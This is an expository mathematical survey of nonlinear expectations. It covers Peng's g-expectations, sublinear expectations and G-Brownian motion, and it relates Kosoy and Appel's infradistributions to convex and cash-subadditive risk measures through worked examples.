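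### Which time-consistent expectations are g-expectations

Coquet, Hu, Mémin and colleagues (2002), in *Filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations and related g-expectations*, a group that included Peng, proved a converse. They considered an expectation 𝓔 for payoffs of finite variance that depend on a Brownian path, with these properties:

- Strictly monotone: a higher payoff has a higher value, and two ordered payoffs have the same value only if they are equal with probability 1.
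- Constant-preserving: 𝓔[c] = c.
- Consistent: every payoff ξ has a value 𝓔ₜ[ξ] at each date t, and replacing ξ by 𝓔ₜ[ξ] on any event known at t, with 0 elsewhere, leaves today's value unchanged.
- Translation-invariant: adding an amount known at date t raises the value at t by that amount.
- Dominated: for some κ, 𝓔[ξ] − 𝓔[η] ≤ 𝓔^κ[ξ − η] for all ξ and η, where 𝓔^κ is the g-expectation with driver κ|z|.

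Every such expectation is a g-expectation for some driver g.

The driver can be derived from the random walk. By translation invariance, the value one step before u and d is (u + d)/2 plus a term that depends only on u − d. This term is the driver times h, and consistency extends the rule from one step to the whole path. The argument doesn't need domination in discrete time, but domination excludes rules whose driver grows without limit as the steps shrink. For example, if each step's value is max(u, d), the extra term is |u − d|/2 = |Z|√h, so the driver is |Z|/√h.

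It also excludes the entropic measure. A payoff of λW₁ has entropic value γλ²/2, which exceeds its value κλ under 𝓔^κ once λ is large. *On g-expectations and filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations* (2023) gives a representation theorem that covers quadratic cases. *Representing filtration consistent nonlinear expectations as g-expectations in general probability spaces* (2011) keeps a domination condition but replaces the Brownian path with a weaker assumption, that the space of finite-variance payoffs is separable. This means that countably many payoffs approximate all the others.

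### Sublinear expectation spaces

A g-expectation depends on a probability model of the Brownian path. Peng's 2010 lecture notes, *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, begin without any probabilities. A *sublinear expectation space* consists of a set Ω of outcomes, a linear space H of payoffs on Ω, and a functional Ê on H that is monotone, constant-preserving, subadditive and positively homogeneous. H contains every constant, and it contains |X| whenever it contains X. Peng preferred expectations to probabilities of events because the probabilities lose information, as Walley's football match showed. *Choquet expectation and Peng's g-expectation* shows that Choquet integrals, which use only the probabilities of events, solve the nonlinear equations behind g-expectations only in very special cases.

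In *Sublinear expectations*, Terán proved that a sublinear expectation on bounded payoffs is exactly Walley's earlier concept of a coherent upper prevision. The argument is the same as the one that matched Walley's three conditions for lower previsions with the four properties, but with the signs reversed. Terán thought that Peng had not noticed the equivalence, although Peng's notes list "upper prevision" as another name for a sublinear expectation. Peng described the notions of distribution and independence as apparently new.

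The *distribution* of X is the whole list of values Ê[φ(X)] for well-behaved functions φ. Peng's example is a box of 100 balls, each white, black or yellow. The owner reveals only that there are as many white balls as black ones, and between 20 and 25 of each. Let X be 1 for a white ball, −1 for a black one and 0 for a yellow one. With p for the probability of a ball that isn't yellow,

Ê[φ(X)] = max over p in [0.4, 0.5] of [p(φ(1) + φ(−1))/2 + (1 − p)φ(0)]

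The mean of X is exactly 0, but its variance can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5.

### Independence has a direction

In Peng's theory, Y is *independent from* X if, for every well-behaved φ,

Ê[φ(X, Y)] = Ê[Ê[φ(x, Y)] at x = X]

To compute the right-hand side, one fixes a value x, takes the upper expectation over Y, and then takes the upper expectation of the result over X. The outcome of X doesn't change the set of possible distributions for Y, but the worst distribution in that set may depend on x.

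Suppose someone draws X from the box, the owner looks at X and restocks the box within the same limits, and someone then draws Y. To make the average of XY² as large as possible, the owner puts in 50 non-yellow balls after a white ball and 40 after a black one. The inner expectation is therefore 0.5 when x = 1 and −0.4 when x = −1. The outer expectation is p(0.5 − 0.4)/2, which is largest at p = 0.5, so Ê[XY²] = 0.025.

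If X is instead independent from Y, the upper expectation of Xy² is 0 for any fixed y, because X has mean 0 whatever the owner does. Hence Ê[XY²] = 0. In Peng's general version of this example, X and Y have the same distribution, with mean 0 and a variance between σ₁² and σ₂². The upper expectation of XY² is (σ₂² − σ₁²)Ê[max(X, 0)] when Y is independent from X, and 0 when X is independent from Y.

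Peng's independence is weaker than ordinary independence, since the owner's strategy makes X and Y² correlated. The set of joint distributions contains every combination of a distribution for the first draw and a rule for the second, so it is rectangular. Kosoy and Appel later built products of infradistributions from nested expectations of this kind.

Independence is symmetric only in special cases. Hu (2011), in *The Independence under Sublinear Expectations*, showed that two variables with uncertain distributions can be independent from each other only if both are *maximally distributed*, meaning that Ê[φ(X)] is the largest value of φ on some closed interval. *Semi-G-normal* (2021) gives the other case, in which each variable has a single known distribution.

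### The law of large numbers

Let Y₁, Y₂, … have the same distribution, with each variable independent from the earlier ones. Write Aₙ for the average of the first n, and let a = −Ê[−Y₁] and b = Ê[Y₁] be the lower and upper means. Peng proved that for every continuous φ that grows at most linearly,

Ê[φ(Aₙ)] → max over v in [a, b] of φ(v)

So the averages need not converge to one number. Their limit is maximally distributed on [a, b], and the set of possible distributions includes the point mass at each point of the interval.

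This is easy to check for the coin whose probability p of showing 1 lies in [0.3, 0.6]. An opponent who knows the earlier results picks p before each toss. The difference between the average result and the average of the opponent's choices has mean 0 and variance at most 1/(4n). The average choice lies in [0.3, 0.6], so the average result ends up close to that interval. The limit of Ê[φ(Aₙ)] is therefore at most the largest value of φ on the interval. The opponent reaches this bound by keeping p fixed at the point v where φ is largest.

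If the payoff is (Aₙ − 0.5)², the upper expectation tends to 0.04, which an opponent achieves with p = 0.3, and the lower expectation tends to 0. If the payoff is the distance from Aₙ to the interval, the upper expectation tends to 0. The theorem doesn't assign probabilities to points inside the interval, so it gives no reason to expect an average near the middle. When a = b, the theorem reduces to the ordinary weak law of large numbers.

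### The central limit theorem and the G-normal distribution

If the mean is exactly 0, the average goes to 0 and a finer question remains about the size of the fluctuations. Let X₁, X₂, … be identically distributed, each independent from the earlier ones, with Ê[X₁] = Ê[−X₁] = 0. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the lower and upper expectations of X₁². Peng proved that

Ê[φ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n)] → Ê[φ(X)]

where X has a *G-normal* distribution. We can find its expectations by solving a version of the heat equation, which in its classical form describes how heat spreads along a rod:

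∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²), with u(0, x) = φ(x)

Then Ê[φ(X)] = u(1, 0). The function G(a) is σ₂²a/2 when a is positive and σ₁²a/2 when a is negative. If the two variances are equal, the equation is the ordinary heat equation and X is an ordinary normal variable.

The equation comes from looking at one term of the sum at a time. Let u be the value of the payoff when a fraction t of the terms remains and the scaled sum so far is x. The next term changes the scaled sum by Xᵢ/√n. The first-order effect on u is proportional to Xᵢ, so its upper expectation is 0. The second-order effect is Xᵢ²/(2n) times the curvature ∂²u/∂x². Its upper expectation uses the largest variance where the curvature is positive and the smallest where it is negative, which gives G(∂²u/∂x²)/n. Under the equation, this cancels the change in u from t falling by 1/n. The remaining errors are small enough that their sum over all n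 terms tends to 0 as n grows.

A convex φ keeps the curvature positive everywhere, so Ê[φ(X)] is the expected value under the normal distribution with variance σ₂². For a concave φ it is the one with variance σ₁². For other functions, no single normal distribution may be enough. With the variances from the box, 0.4 and 0.5, the limit values are:

| Function of X | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Range over normal distributions with a fixed variance |
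| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X² | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| X⁴ | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| X if positive, else 0 | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.252 to 0.282 |
| 1 if X is positive, else 0 | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the owner of the box makes a positive sum more likely by keeping the variance high while the sum is negative and low once it is positive. The upper probability is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂).

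The third moment shows the same effect after two draws. For every fixed p, the expected value of (X₁ + X₂)³ is 0, but with restocking, its upper expectation is 3Ê[X₁X₂²] = 0.075. Peng sets the limiting version, Ê[X³] > 0, as an exercise.

Peng thought the convex case explained why traders can use normal distributions successfully without checking that their data fit one. A call option has a convex payoff, so a normal distribution with a well-chosen variance gives the right upper value. He added that the calculation is very risky for someone who doesn't understand the reasoning behind it.

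### Uncertain volatility

*G-Brownian motion* is a continuous path B whose increments are G-normal and independent from the earlier path. The increment over a period of length h has the distribution of √h times B₁. *G-expectation*, with a capital G, is the corresponding sublinear expectation on payoffs that depend on the whole path. It allows any volatility between σ₁ and σ₂, while the g-expectation with driver κ|z| allows any drift up to κ. Avellaneda, Levy and Paras, and separately Lyons, had studied option prices under uncertain volatility in 1995.

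A single path over a finite period determines the volatility of a Brownian motion but not its drift. Divide a unit of time into n equal parts, square the change over each part and add up the squares. If the variance is a constant 0.5, the sum has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5√(2/n), which is about 0.007 when n is 10,000. As n grows, the sum converges to 0.5 on almost every path. With variance 0.4 it converges to 0.4, so the two distributions are concentrated on disjoint sets of paths and are called *mutually singular*. Adding a bounded drift doesn't change the limit. Over a finite period it also doesn't change which events have probability zero, so one reference distribution works for every such drift.

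No single distribution can play that role for volatility. Suppose some P gave positive probability to every event that has positive probability under at least one of the constant-variance distributions. Then, for each variance between 0.4 and 0.5, P would give positive probability to the set of paths whose squared changes add up to that variance. There are uncountably many of these sets and they are disjoint, but P can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint sets.

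So no g-expectation can dominate G-expectation, as Denis and colleagues point out. If the reference model has variance 0.4, the event that the squares add up to 0.5 has probability zero for every drift, but its upper probability under G-expectation is 1. Denis and colleagues also have to replace "with probability 1" with *quasi-surely*, which means outside a set that has probability zero under every distribution considered.

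G-expectation can still be represented by a set of distributions. Let θ be a volatility process that takes values between σ₁ and σ₂ and may depend on the path so far. Let P_θ be the distribution of the path ∫θ dW, where W is an ordinary Brownian motion. Denis and colleagues showed that G-expectation is the largest expected value over all the P_θ, for bounded payoffs that depend smoothly enough on the path at finitely many dates.

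1. Let v(t, x) be the largest expected value of φ when the path is at x at time t, over all volatility processes from t onward.
2. A volatility process can respond to the past, so the best choice up to time t + h can continue with the best choice from wherever the path has then arrived. Hence v(t, x) is the largest expected value of v at time t + h.
3. Over a short period, a volatility of θ adds θ²/2 times the curvature of v per unit of time. The largest such amount is G of the curvature, so v satisfies Peng's heat equation, run backward from T.
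4. The equation has only one solution of the appropriate kind, so v agrees with the G-expectation.

Working back from the last date gives the expectation of a payoff that depends on several dates. Constant volatilities alone would not be enough, since B₁ is positive with probability exactly 1/2 under each of them.

The set of distributions P_θ is also *tight*, meaning that for every ε > 0, one compact set of paths has probability at least 1 − ε under all of them. This holds because the expected fourth power of the path's change over a period of length h is at most a constant times h², with the same constant for every volatility process. Adding the limits of sequences of P_θ makes the set *weakly compact*. Every sequence in it then has a subsequence whose expected values converge, for all bounded continuous payoffs, to those of some member of the set.

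The representation extends to a payoff if the contribution of its large values to the upper expectation shrinks to zero as the threshold for "large" rises, and if the payoff is *quasi-continuous*, possibly after changing it on a set that has probability zero under every distribution. Quasi-continuous means continuous outside open sets of arbitrarily small upper probability. This can be a strong restriction. In one of Denis and colleagues' examples, the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and for each number the set of distributions includes the one that gives it probability 1. Every point then has upper probability 1, so only continuous payoffs qualify.

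### The Monte Carlo formula

The Monte Carlo method estimates an expected value by simulating a variable many times and averaging the results. Peng proposed an analogue for sublinear expectations in a 2009 survey and in his plenary lecture at the 2010 International Congress of Mathematicians. For identically distributed X₁, X₂, …, each independent from the earlier ones, his formula is

Ê[φ(X)] = lim sup of (φ(X₁) + … + φ(Xₙ))/n, almost surely

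where the lim sup is the highest level that the averages keep returning to. If this were right, a single long simulation would give an upper expectation without any search over distributions.

Terán refuted it with the binary digits of the natural numbers. The outcomes are 0, 1, 2, …, and Ê[f] is the supremum of f over all of them, which amounts to complete ignorance about the outcome. Let Xₙ be the outcome's nth binary digit from the right. For 13, which is 1101 in binary, the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1, followed by zeros.

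Each digit can be 0 or 1, so all the digits have the same distribution, with lower mean 0 and upper mean 1. Each digit is also independent from the earlier ones, because any string of n digits belongs to some number. The next digit can therefore be 0 or 1 whatever the earlier digits are, and the joint supremum equals the nested one. The average of the first n digits can be any of 0, 1/n, …, 1, so the upper expectation of φ applied to this average converges to the largest value of φ on [0, 1], as in Peng's law of large numbers.

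But every natural number has only finitely many binary digits equal to 1, so the average of its digits tends to 0. For 13, the average is 3/4 after four digits and 0.03 after a hundred. With φ(x) = x, Peng's formula gives a lim sup of 1, although the actual limit is 0 for every outcome.

The two limits differ because the law of large numbers takes the worst outcome separately for each n, while a simulation follows one outcome as n grows. For each n, the first n binary digits of 2ⁿ − 1 are all 1, so an average of 1 is always possible after n digits. But the number that achieves it changes with n, and the average for 2ⁿ − 1 falls to 1/2 after 2n digits.

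Complete ignorance over an infinite set is an extreme example and, unlike G-expectation, it is not *regular*. An expectation is regular if the upper expectations of bounded continuous payoffs tend to 0 whenever the payoffs decrease to 0 at every outcome. In Terán's example, the payoff that is 1 for numbers above n and 0 otherwise decreases to 0 at every outcome as n grows, yet its upper expectation stays at 1. Denis and colleagues showed that the upper expectation over a set of distributions is regular exactly when the set is relatively compact, meaning that adding its limits makes it weakly compact.

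The formula fails even for regular expectations. The coin with p in [0.3, 0.6] gives a regular expectation on sequences of tosses, and one of the possible distributions keeps p at 0.45 throughout. Under that distribution the averages converge to 0.45 with probability 1, while the formula requires 0.6. Zhang (2023), in *The Limit Points of the Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sub-linear Expectations*, proved a much more general result for regular expectations. The averages can converge to any given point between the lower and upper means with upper probability 1. The set of points they approach infinitely often can also be the whole interval with upper probability 1. So the lim sup may equal the upper mean, as in Peng's formula, or any other point in the interval. Peng's notes became a book in 2019, but given these results, no later exposition could correctly state the formula as an almost-sure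 rule.

Strong laws of large numbers give a weaker guarantee, that, under suitable conditions, the long-run averages stay between the lower and upper means quasi-surely. A simulated average of φ(Xᵢ) can therefore fall short of Ê[φ(X)] in the long run but can't exceed it. Chen proved such a law in 2016, and *The sufficient and necessary conditions of the strong law of large numbers* (2021) removed the assumption that upper probabilities are continuous.

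Jin and Peng (2016) showed in *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Maximal Distribution* that if observations are maximally distributed and each is independent from the earlier ones, the largest observation is the largest unbiased estimator of the upper mean, and the smallest observation is the smallest unbiased estimator of the lower mean. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Maximal Distribution under Sublinear Expectation* (2023) derives the same two estimators by maximum likelihood. By the law of large numbers, averages over long blocks of data are approximately maximally distributed, so the largest block average can be used to estimate the upper mean.

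"Unbiased" here means that the upper expectation of the estimator equals the upper mean. The lower expectation of the largest observation is still the lower mean, so the estimate may fall anywhere in the interval. If every toss of the coin happened to have p = 0.45, the largest average among 100 blocks of 10,000 tosses would be about 0.46, and nothing in the data would show that p could have been 0.6.

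## Infradistributions and their matches among risk measures, 2020

Convex risk measures attach a constant to each probability distribution, and cash-subadditive ones also allow measures with total mass below 1. Infradistributions combine constants with measures of any total mass, including masses above 1. Kosoy and Appel also fixed the scale by requiring a sure payoff of 0 to have value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 to have value 1. Risk measures in finance usually have to meet only the first condition, and the second affects how closely some infradistributions match them.

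### A-measures and the two definitions

An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on the outcomes and b ≥ 0 is a constant. It assigns a payoff f the value m(f) + b. If m has total mass λ > 0, then m = λμ for some probability distribution μ, and the value is λμ(f) + b. The "a" stands for "affine", which means linear plus a constant.

The earlier example of Ellsberg's 90-ball urn gave one a-measure for each p. The constant in each was 2/3 − p, the expected payoff from yellow when yellow paid 1.

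Kosoy and Appel's later definition, from 2020, covers bounded continuous payoffs on a *Polish space*. This is a space that has a complete metric and a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point. Finite sets, the natural numbers and the real line are examples. In its set form, an *infradistribution* is a set H of a-measures with these properties:

- H is closed and convex.
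- H is upper-complete: if (m, b) is in H, then so is (m, b + c) for every c ≥ 0.
- The measures m that occur in H all lie inside one compact set of measures.
- Some a-measure in H has b = 0, some a-measure in H has λ + b = 1, and none has λ + b < 1.

In its functional form, an infradistribution is a function h that assigns a number to each bounded continuous payoff and has these properties:

- Monotone: if f never pays more than g, then h(f) ≤ h(g).
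- Concave: h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ th(f) + (1 − t)h(g) for every t between 0 and 1.
- Normalized: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
- Lipschitz: there is a number L such that changing a payoff by at most d in every outcome changes its value by at most Ld.
- Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0, payoffs on some compact set determine all but a fraction ε of the behaviour of h. This holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes.

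By the duality theorem, the two forms correspond one-to-one, through the formulas

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of [m(f) + b]

H = {(m, b) : b ≥ h\*(m)}, where h\*(m) = sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)]

Here h\* is the convex conjugate again. The second formula collects every a-measure whose value is never below h.

To go from H to h, we can read off most of the properties one at a time.

| Condition on H | Property of h |
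| --- | --- |
| No measure m has a negative part | Monotone |
| The smallest b is 0 | h(0) = 0 |
| The smallest λ + b is 1 | h(1) = 1 |
| The measures lie inside a compact set | Lipschitz, with compact almost-support |

In the last row, compactness puts an upper bound on the masses λ, and this bound serves as L. Concavity needs no condition, because the infimum of any collection of affine functions is concave. The remaining conditions on H make it unique. Adding boundary points, mixtures or larger constants to a set of a-measures never changes the infimum, so H is the largest set that gives h.

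For the other direction, start with h and take any pair (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f.

1. Suppose m(f) were negative for some f ≥ 0. Then m(tf) + b would fall without limit as t grew, but h(tf) ≥ h(0) = 0. So m has no negative part.
2. Setting f = 0 gives b ≥ h(0) = 0, so (m, b) is an a-measure.
3. A sure loss of t gives −λt + b ≥ h(−t) ≥ −Lt. For this to hold for every t, λ can't exceed L.
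4. Because h is concave and continuous, the separating hyperplane theorem gives, for each payoff g, an affine function that is never below h and equals h at g. The infimum over H is therefore exactly h. (With infinitely many outcomes, compact almost-support ensures that the affine function comes from a countably additive measure.)

A *minimal point* of H is an a-measure whose constant b cannot be lowered without leaving H, so b = h\*(m). The minimal points alone determine h. With finitely many outcomes, it may be enough to store only the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points, as a polygon can be stored by its corners. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. For the functional that takes the smaller of the expected value at p = 0.5 and 1 plus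 the expected value at p = 0.8, two a-measures are enough. The entropic value −log P(e^(−f)) cannot be stored exactly as a finite list, because relative entropy is strictly convex and so every distribution is a corner.

Kosoy and Appel's first definition used only payoffs between 0 and 1, on a compact space, and its sets also contained some measures with negative parts. For example, the pair made of a weight of −1 on outcome 0 and the constant 1 gives f the value 1 − f(0). This is never negative when f lies between 0 and 1, so adding the pair to an a-measure in the set never lowers the infimum. But if f(0) = 2, the pair has value −1. Once all bounded payoffs are allowed, only a positive constant can be added without ever lowering the infimum, so the sets no longer contain measures with negative parts. Kosoy and Appel changed the definition mainly because some operations, such as combining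 two infradistributions into the least one above both, behaved badly under the first definition.

Kosoy and Appel claimed little originality for this part of the theory. Three early theorems show that payoffs account for all the relevant linear functionals on a-measures, that every element of a closed set lies above a minimal point, and that closed convex sets with different minimal points assign different values to some payoff. Kosoy and Appel called these theorems fairly elementary and thought that someone had probably proved them more generally in convex analysis. They found the ideas independently before learning of imprecise probability and Peng's book on nonlinear expectations. They claimed as new the link to reinforcement learning and the extra data attached to the distributions, which gives a dynamically consistent update.

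The extra data were new only for masses above 1, since the penalties of Föllmer and Schied and of El Karoui and Ravanelli are data of the same kind. This comparison does not cover the use of the data in updating.

### The table of matches

Kosoy and Appel named several special classes of infradistributions. Each has a rule for h and an equivalent condition on the minimal points.

| Class | Rule for h | Minimal points | Match |
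| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + ah(f) for a ≥ 0 | λ = 1, b = 0 | −h(f) is a coherent risk measure; −h(−f) is a sublinear expectation |
| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 | −h is a convex risk measure with penalty b |
| 1-Lipschitz | h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c for c ≥ 0 | λ ≤ 1 | −h is a convex cash-subadditive risk measure, with the extra condition h(1) = 1 |
| Homogeneous | h(af) = ah(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0, so λ ≥ 1 | h is the smallest value over a set of measures of mass at least 1 |
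| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + ah(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1, so λ ≤ 1 | 1 − h(f) is a sublinear, cash-subadditive measure of the shortfall of f below 1 |

With infinitely many outcomes, the matches also depend on continuity conditions. Every derivation starts from the inequality m(f) + b ≥ h(f), which holds for every a-measure (m, b) in H.

**C-additive.** For a sure amount c the inequality is λc + b ≥ h(c). If h(c) = c, then (λ − 1)c + b ≥ 0 for every c, positive or negative, which is possible only if λ = 1. Conversely, if λ = 1 at every minimal point, then adding c to a payoff raises every term in the infimum by c. The duality formula becomes

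−h(f) = sup over μ of [μ(−f) − h\*(μ)]

This is the penalty formula for convex risk measures, and the constant b of a minimal point is the smallest penalty. The condition h(0) = 0 means the zero payoff needs no capital, and h(1) = 1 then follows from cash invariance. So the entropic value is an infradistribution, with b equal to the relative entropy. In the literature on imprecise probability, Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement* similarly generalized Walley's coherent previsions by dropping homogeneity, and applied the result to risk measures.

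An infradistribution h is **homogeneous** if h(af) = ah(f). Then h(f) − m(f) also scales with f, so its supremum is either 0 or infinite, and every minimal point therefore has b = 0. Since λ + b is at least 1 throughout H, every minimal point has mass at least 1. Conversely, if b = 0 at every minimal point, h is an infimum of linear functions and is therefore homogeneous.

Decision theory has a close counterpart. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, gave each prior p a confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1. Their agent ranks acts by

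min over p with φ(p) ≥ α₀ of p(u(f))/φ(p)

where α₀ > 0 is a threshold. The measure p/φ(p) has mass 1/φ(p), which lies between 1 and 1/α₀, so the threshold supplies the Lipschitz bound. A sure utility of 1 is worth 1 as long as some prior has confidence 1. If utility is never negative, dividing by a low confidence raises the expected utility, and the prior is less likely to be the worst one. For losses this is the wrong way round. A sure loss of 1 is worth −1/φ(p) under p, so the prior with the least confidence decides its value. Infradistributions have to value losses too, so the interpretation of 1/λ as confidence works only for payoffs that are at least 0.

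**Crisp.** Setting c = 0 in the rule gives homogeneity, and setting a = 1 gives C-additivity. The minimal points therefore have b = 0 and λ = 1, so they are probability distributions. This makes h the lower expectation over a credal set, and the usual sign conversions apply. Kosoy and Appel identified crisp infradistributions with Peng's sublinear expectations and Walley's lower previsions. They wrote □X for the set of all infradistributions on X, but *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) uses the same notation for credal sets alone.

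A functional h is **1-Lipschitz** if changing a payoff by at most d in every outcome changes its value by at most d. For a monotone functional, this is equivalent to cash subadditivity. If g ≤ f + d everywhere, then h(g) ≤ h(f + d) ≤ h(f) + d, and exchanging f and g gives the other bound. Step 3 of the duality proof, with L = 1, shows that every minimal point has mass λ ≤ 1. Conversely, if no minimal point has mass above 1, adding c ≥ 0 to a payoff raises each term in the infimum by at most c, so h(f + c) ≤ h(f) + c. The minimal points are the measures with penalties in El Karoui and Ravanelli's formula. *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* (2015) describes these measures as subprobabilities.

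The match covers only convex risk measures, because h is concave. Expected loss capped at 10 is cash-subadditive and quasiconvex but not convex, so no infradistribution corresponds to it. *Cash-subadditive risk measures without quasi-convexity* (2021) drops the quasiconvexity requirement too, and represents every cash-subadditive risk measure as the lower envelope of a family of quasiconvex ones.

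**Cohomogeneous.** Here the rule for h is easier to understand if we measure payoffs from 1. Let s = 1 − f be the shortfall of f below 1, which is negative where f pays more than 1, and define

U(s) = 1 − h(1 − s)

The rule for h then becomes U(as) = aU(s). An a-measure gives f the value λ + b − m(s), so the scaling argument for homogeneous infradistributions applies with λ + b − 1 in place of b. Therefore λ + b = 1 at every minimal point. Hence U(s) is the largest value of m(s) over a set of measures with mass at most 1. The condition h(0) = 0 gives U(1) = 1, so at least one of these measures has mass exactly 1.

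Since b = 1 − λ, we can also interpret b as the probability of an extra outcome that always pays 1. Kosoy and Appel suggested this interpretation and called the extra outcome Nirvana. A cohomogeneous infradistribution is then a credal set on the larger outcome space, applied to the payoff that equals f on the original outcomes and 1 in Nirvana. El Karoui and Ravanelli similarly added an outcome to represent default, in which a position pays 0 instead of 1.

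There seems to be no standard name for this class in finance. The closest relatives are the risk measures in *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011), which ignore gains. One of them is a version of the entropic measure that replaces every gain by 0 before it computes the risk. If we replace every payoff above 1 by 1 and then take a lower expectation over a credal set C, the result is

h(f) = min over P in C of P(min(f, 1))

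which is cohomogeneous, because U(s) is then the largest expected value of max(s, 0) over C. The entropic version isn't homogeneous in the loss, so shifting it to start from 1 does not give a cohomogeneous infradistribution. Nor do all cohomogeneous infradistributions ignore payoffs above 1.

An infradistribution that belongs to any two of the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive classes is crisp. For instance, homogeneity gives b = 0 and cohomogeneity gives λ + b = 1, so together they give λ = 1. A homogeneous infradistribution that is 1-Lipschitz is also crisp, because homogeneity makes its masses at least 1 and the Lipschitz condition makes them at most 1.

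Many infradistributions belong to none of the classes. For example, if P is a probability distribution, the a-measures (2P, 0) and (P/2, 1/2) give h(f) = min(2P(f), P(f)/2 + 1/2). Then h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, but the constant function 1/3 has value 2/3. Ordinary expected utility gives other examples. The functional h(f) = P(u(f)) is an infradistribution for any increasing, concave and Lipschitz utility function u with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, even though the agent has no doubt about P.

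Aryal and colleagues build beliefs with two operations. A *classical mixture* averages infradistributions with prior weights, and a *Knightian mixture* takes the smallest of their values. If every component satisfies a rule in the table, so does either mixture. For two coins that show 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, a classical mixture with equal weights gives a single coin with probability 0.45, whereas the Knightian mixture gives the credal set [0.3, 0.6].

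### What the normalization changes

Suppose a functional v is monotone, concave and Lipschitz but not normalized. As long as v(1) is greater than v(0), Kosoy and Appel normalize it by shifting and rescaling:

h(f) = [v(f) − v(0)] / [v(1) − v(0)]

They compared this to rescaling a utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1. The ranking of payoffs stays the same, but the masses change, and the row of the table can change too.

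The earlier example with an uncertain discount factor D between 0.9 and 1 shows the difference. If ρ₀ is coherent, then −R(f) is the smallest value of f over a set of measures with mass between 0.9 and 1. It is homogeneous and cash-subadditive, but a sure 1 is worth only 0.9, so it is not an infradistribution. Dividing by 0.9 repairs this and raises the masses to between 1 and about 1.11. A sure extra c ≥ 0 used to add at most c to the value of a payoff. Now it adds at least c, so the functional is *cash-superadditive*:

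h(f + c) ≥ h(f) + c for c ≥ 0

The division changes the unit of account from a dollar today to a sure dollar received at the future date. This makes no difference to an agent that only ranks payoffs, but it matters to a regulator because the charge for a sure loss of 10 rises from 10 to 11.11.

A second way to turn the discount example into an infradistribution is to keep the masses and make 1 the reference point instead of 0. Setting h(f) = 1 − R(f − 1) adds the constant 1 − λ to each measure of mass λ. The result is cohomogeneous and still cash-subadditive. It ranks some payoffs differently from the first infradistribution, so it is a different belief rather than a rescaling.

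| Sure amount | Original value, D in [0.9, 1] | Divided by 0.9 | Measured from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −10 | −11.11 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 11 | 10 |

In the last column, discounting begins only above 1. The same is true of every 1-Lipschitz infradistribution that discounts sure amounts at all. For a sure amount c, h(c) is concave in c and its slope is never above 1. It rises by 1 between c = 0 and c = 1, so its slope there must be 1. By concavity, the slope can't be smaller further to the left, so it is also 1 for every negative c. Hence h(c) = c for all c ≤ 1. If a bank discounts small sure gains, its valuation can't match a 1-Lipschitz infradistribution unless its payoffs are shifted.

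When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, those two numbers are natural choices for normalization because they are the worst and best payoffs. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that the choice of 1 becomes more arbitrary once payoffs can be any size, and they mentioned two alternatives. One requires h(−1) = −1. The discount example already satisfies this, so its masses would remain between 0.9 and 1. The other requires h(c) to have slope 1 as c increases from 0. The slope in the example is 0.9, so this alternative means dividing by 0.9 again. For C-additive infradistributions, all three normalizations agree.

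### A bet that no credal set would recommend

Kosoy used a small example to show how beliefs that aren't crisp can lead to different decisions. There are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the distributions that make one of them certain. The a-measures 3δ₀ and δ₁, both with b = 0, generate the infradistribution, so a payoff of x on outcome 0 and y on outcome 1 has the value

h(x, y) = min(3x, y)

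An agent has 1/2 and can bet any part of it at even odds. If it stakes s on outcome 1, its payoff is (1/2 − s, 1/2 + s).

| Stake on outcome 1 | Value under 3δ₀ | Value under δ₁ | Value of the bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best stake is 1/4, which makes the bet worth 3/4. With a smaller stake, δ₁ gives the lower value, so staking more on outcome 1 raises the value of the bet. With a larger stake, 3δ₀ gives the lower value, and each further dollar staked lowers it by 3. Staking money on outcome 0 only lowers the value under δ₁.

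With a crisp belief, the agent would bet nothing or everything. Suppose the probability p of outcome 1 lies in a credal set with smallest value q. A stake of s on outcome 1 has a worst-case expected value of 1/2 + s(2q − 1). This is linear in s, so the best stake is 0 if q is below 1/2 and the whole 1/2 if q is above it. If q is exactly 1/2, all stakes are equally good. The same argument applies to bets on outcome 0. For the interval [0.3, 0.6], either bet loses money on average in the worst case, so the agent keeps its 1/2.

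Chateauneuf and Faro's formula also gives 3/4. The mixtures of 3δ₀ and δ₁ give each p a mass of 3/(1 + 2p). The corresponding confidence is (1 + 2p)/3, which rises from 1/3 when outcome 0 is certain to 1 when outcome 1 is certain. The payoff at the best stake is (1/4, 3/4), and its expected value is (1 + 2p)/4. Dividing by the confidence gives 3/4 for every p, so the stake protects the agent equally against all the distributions.

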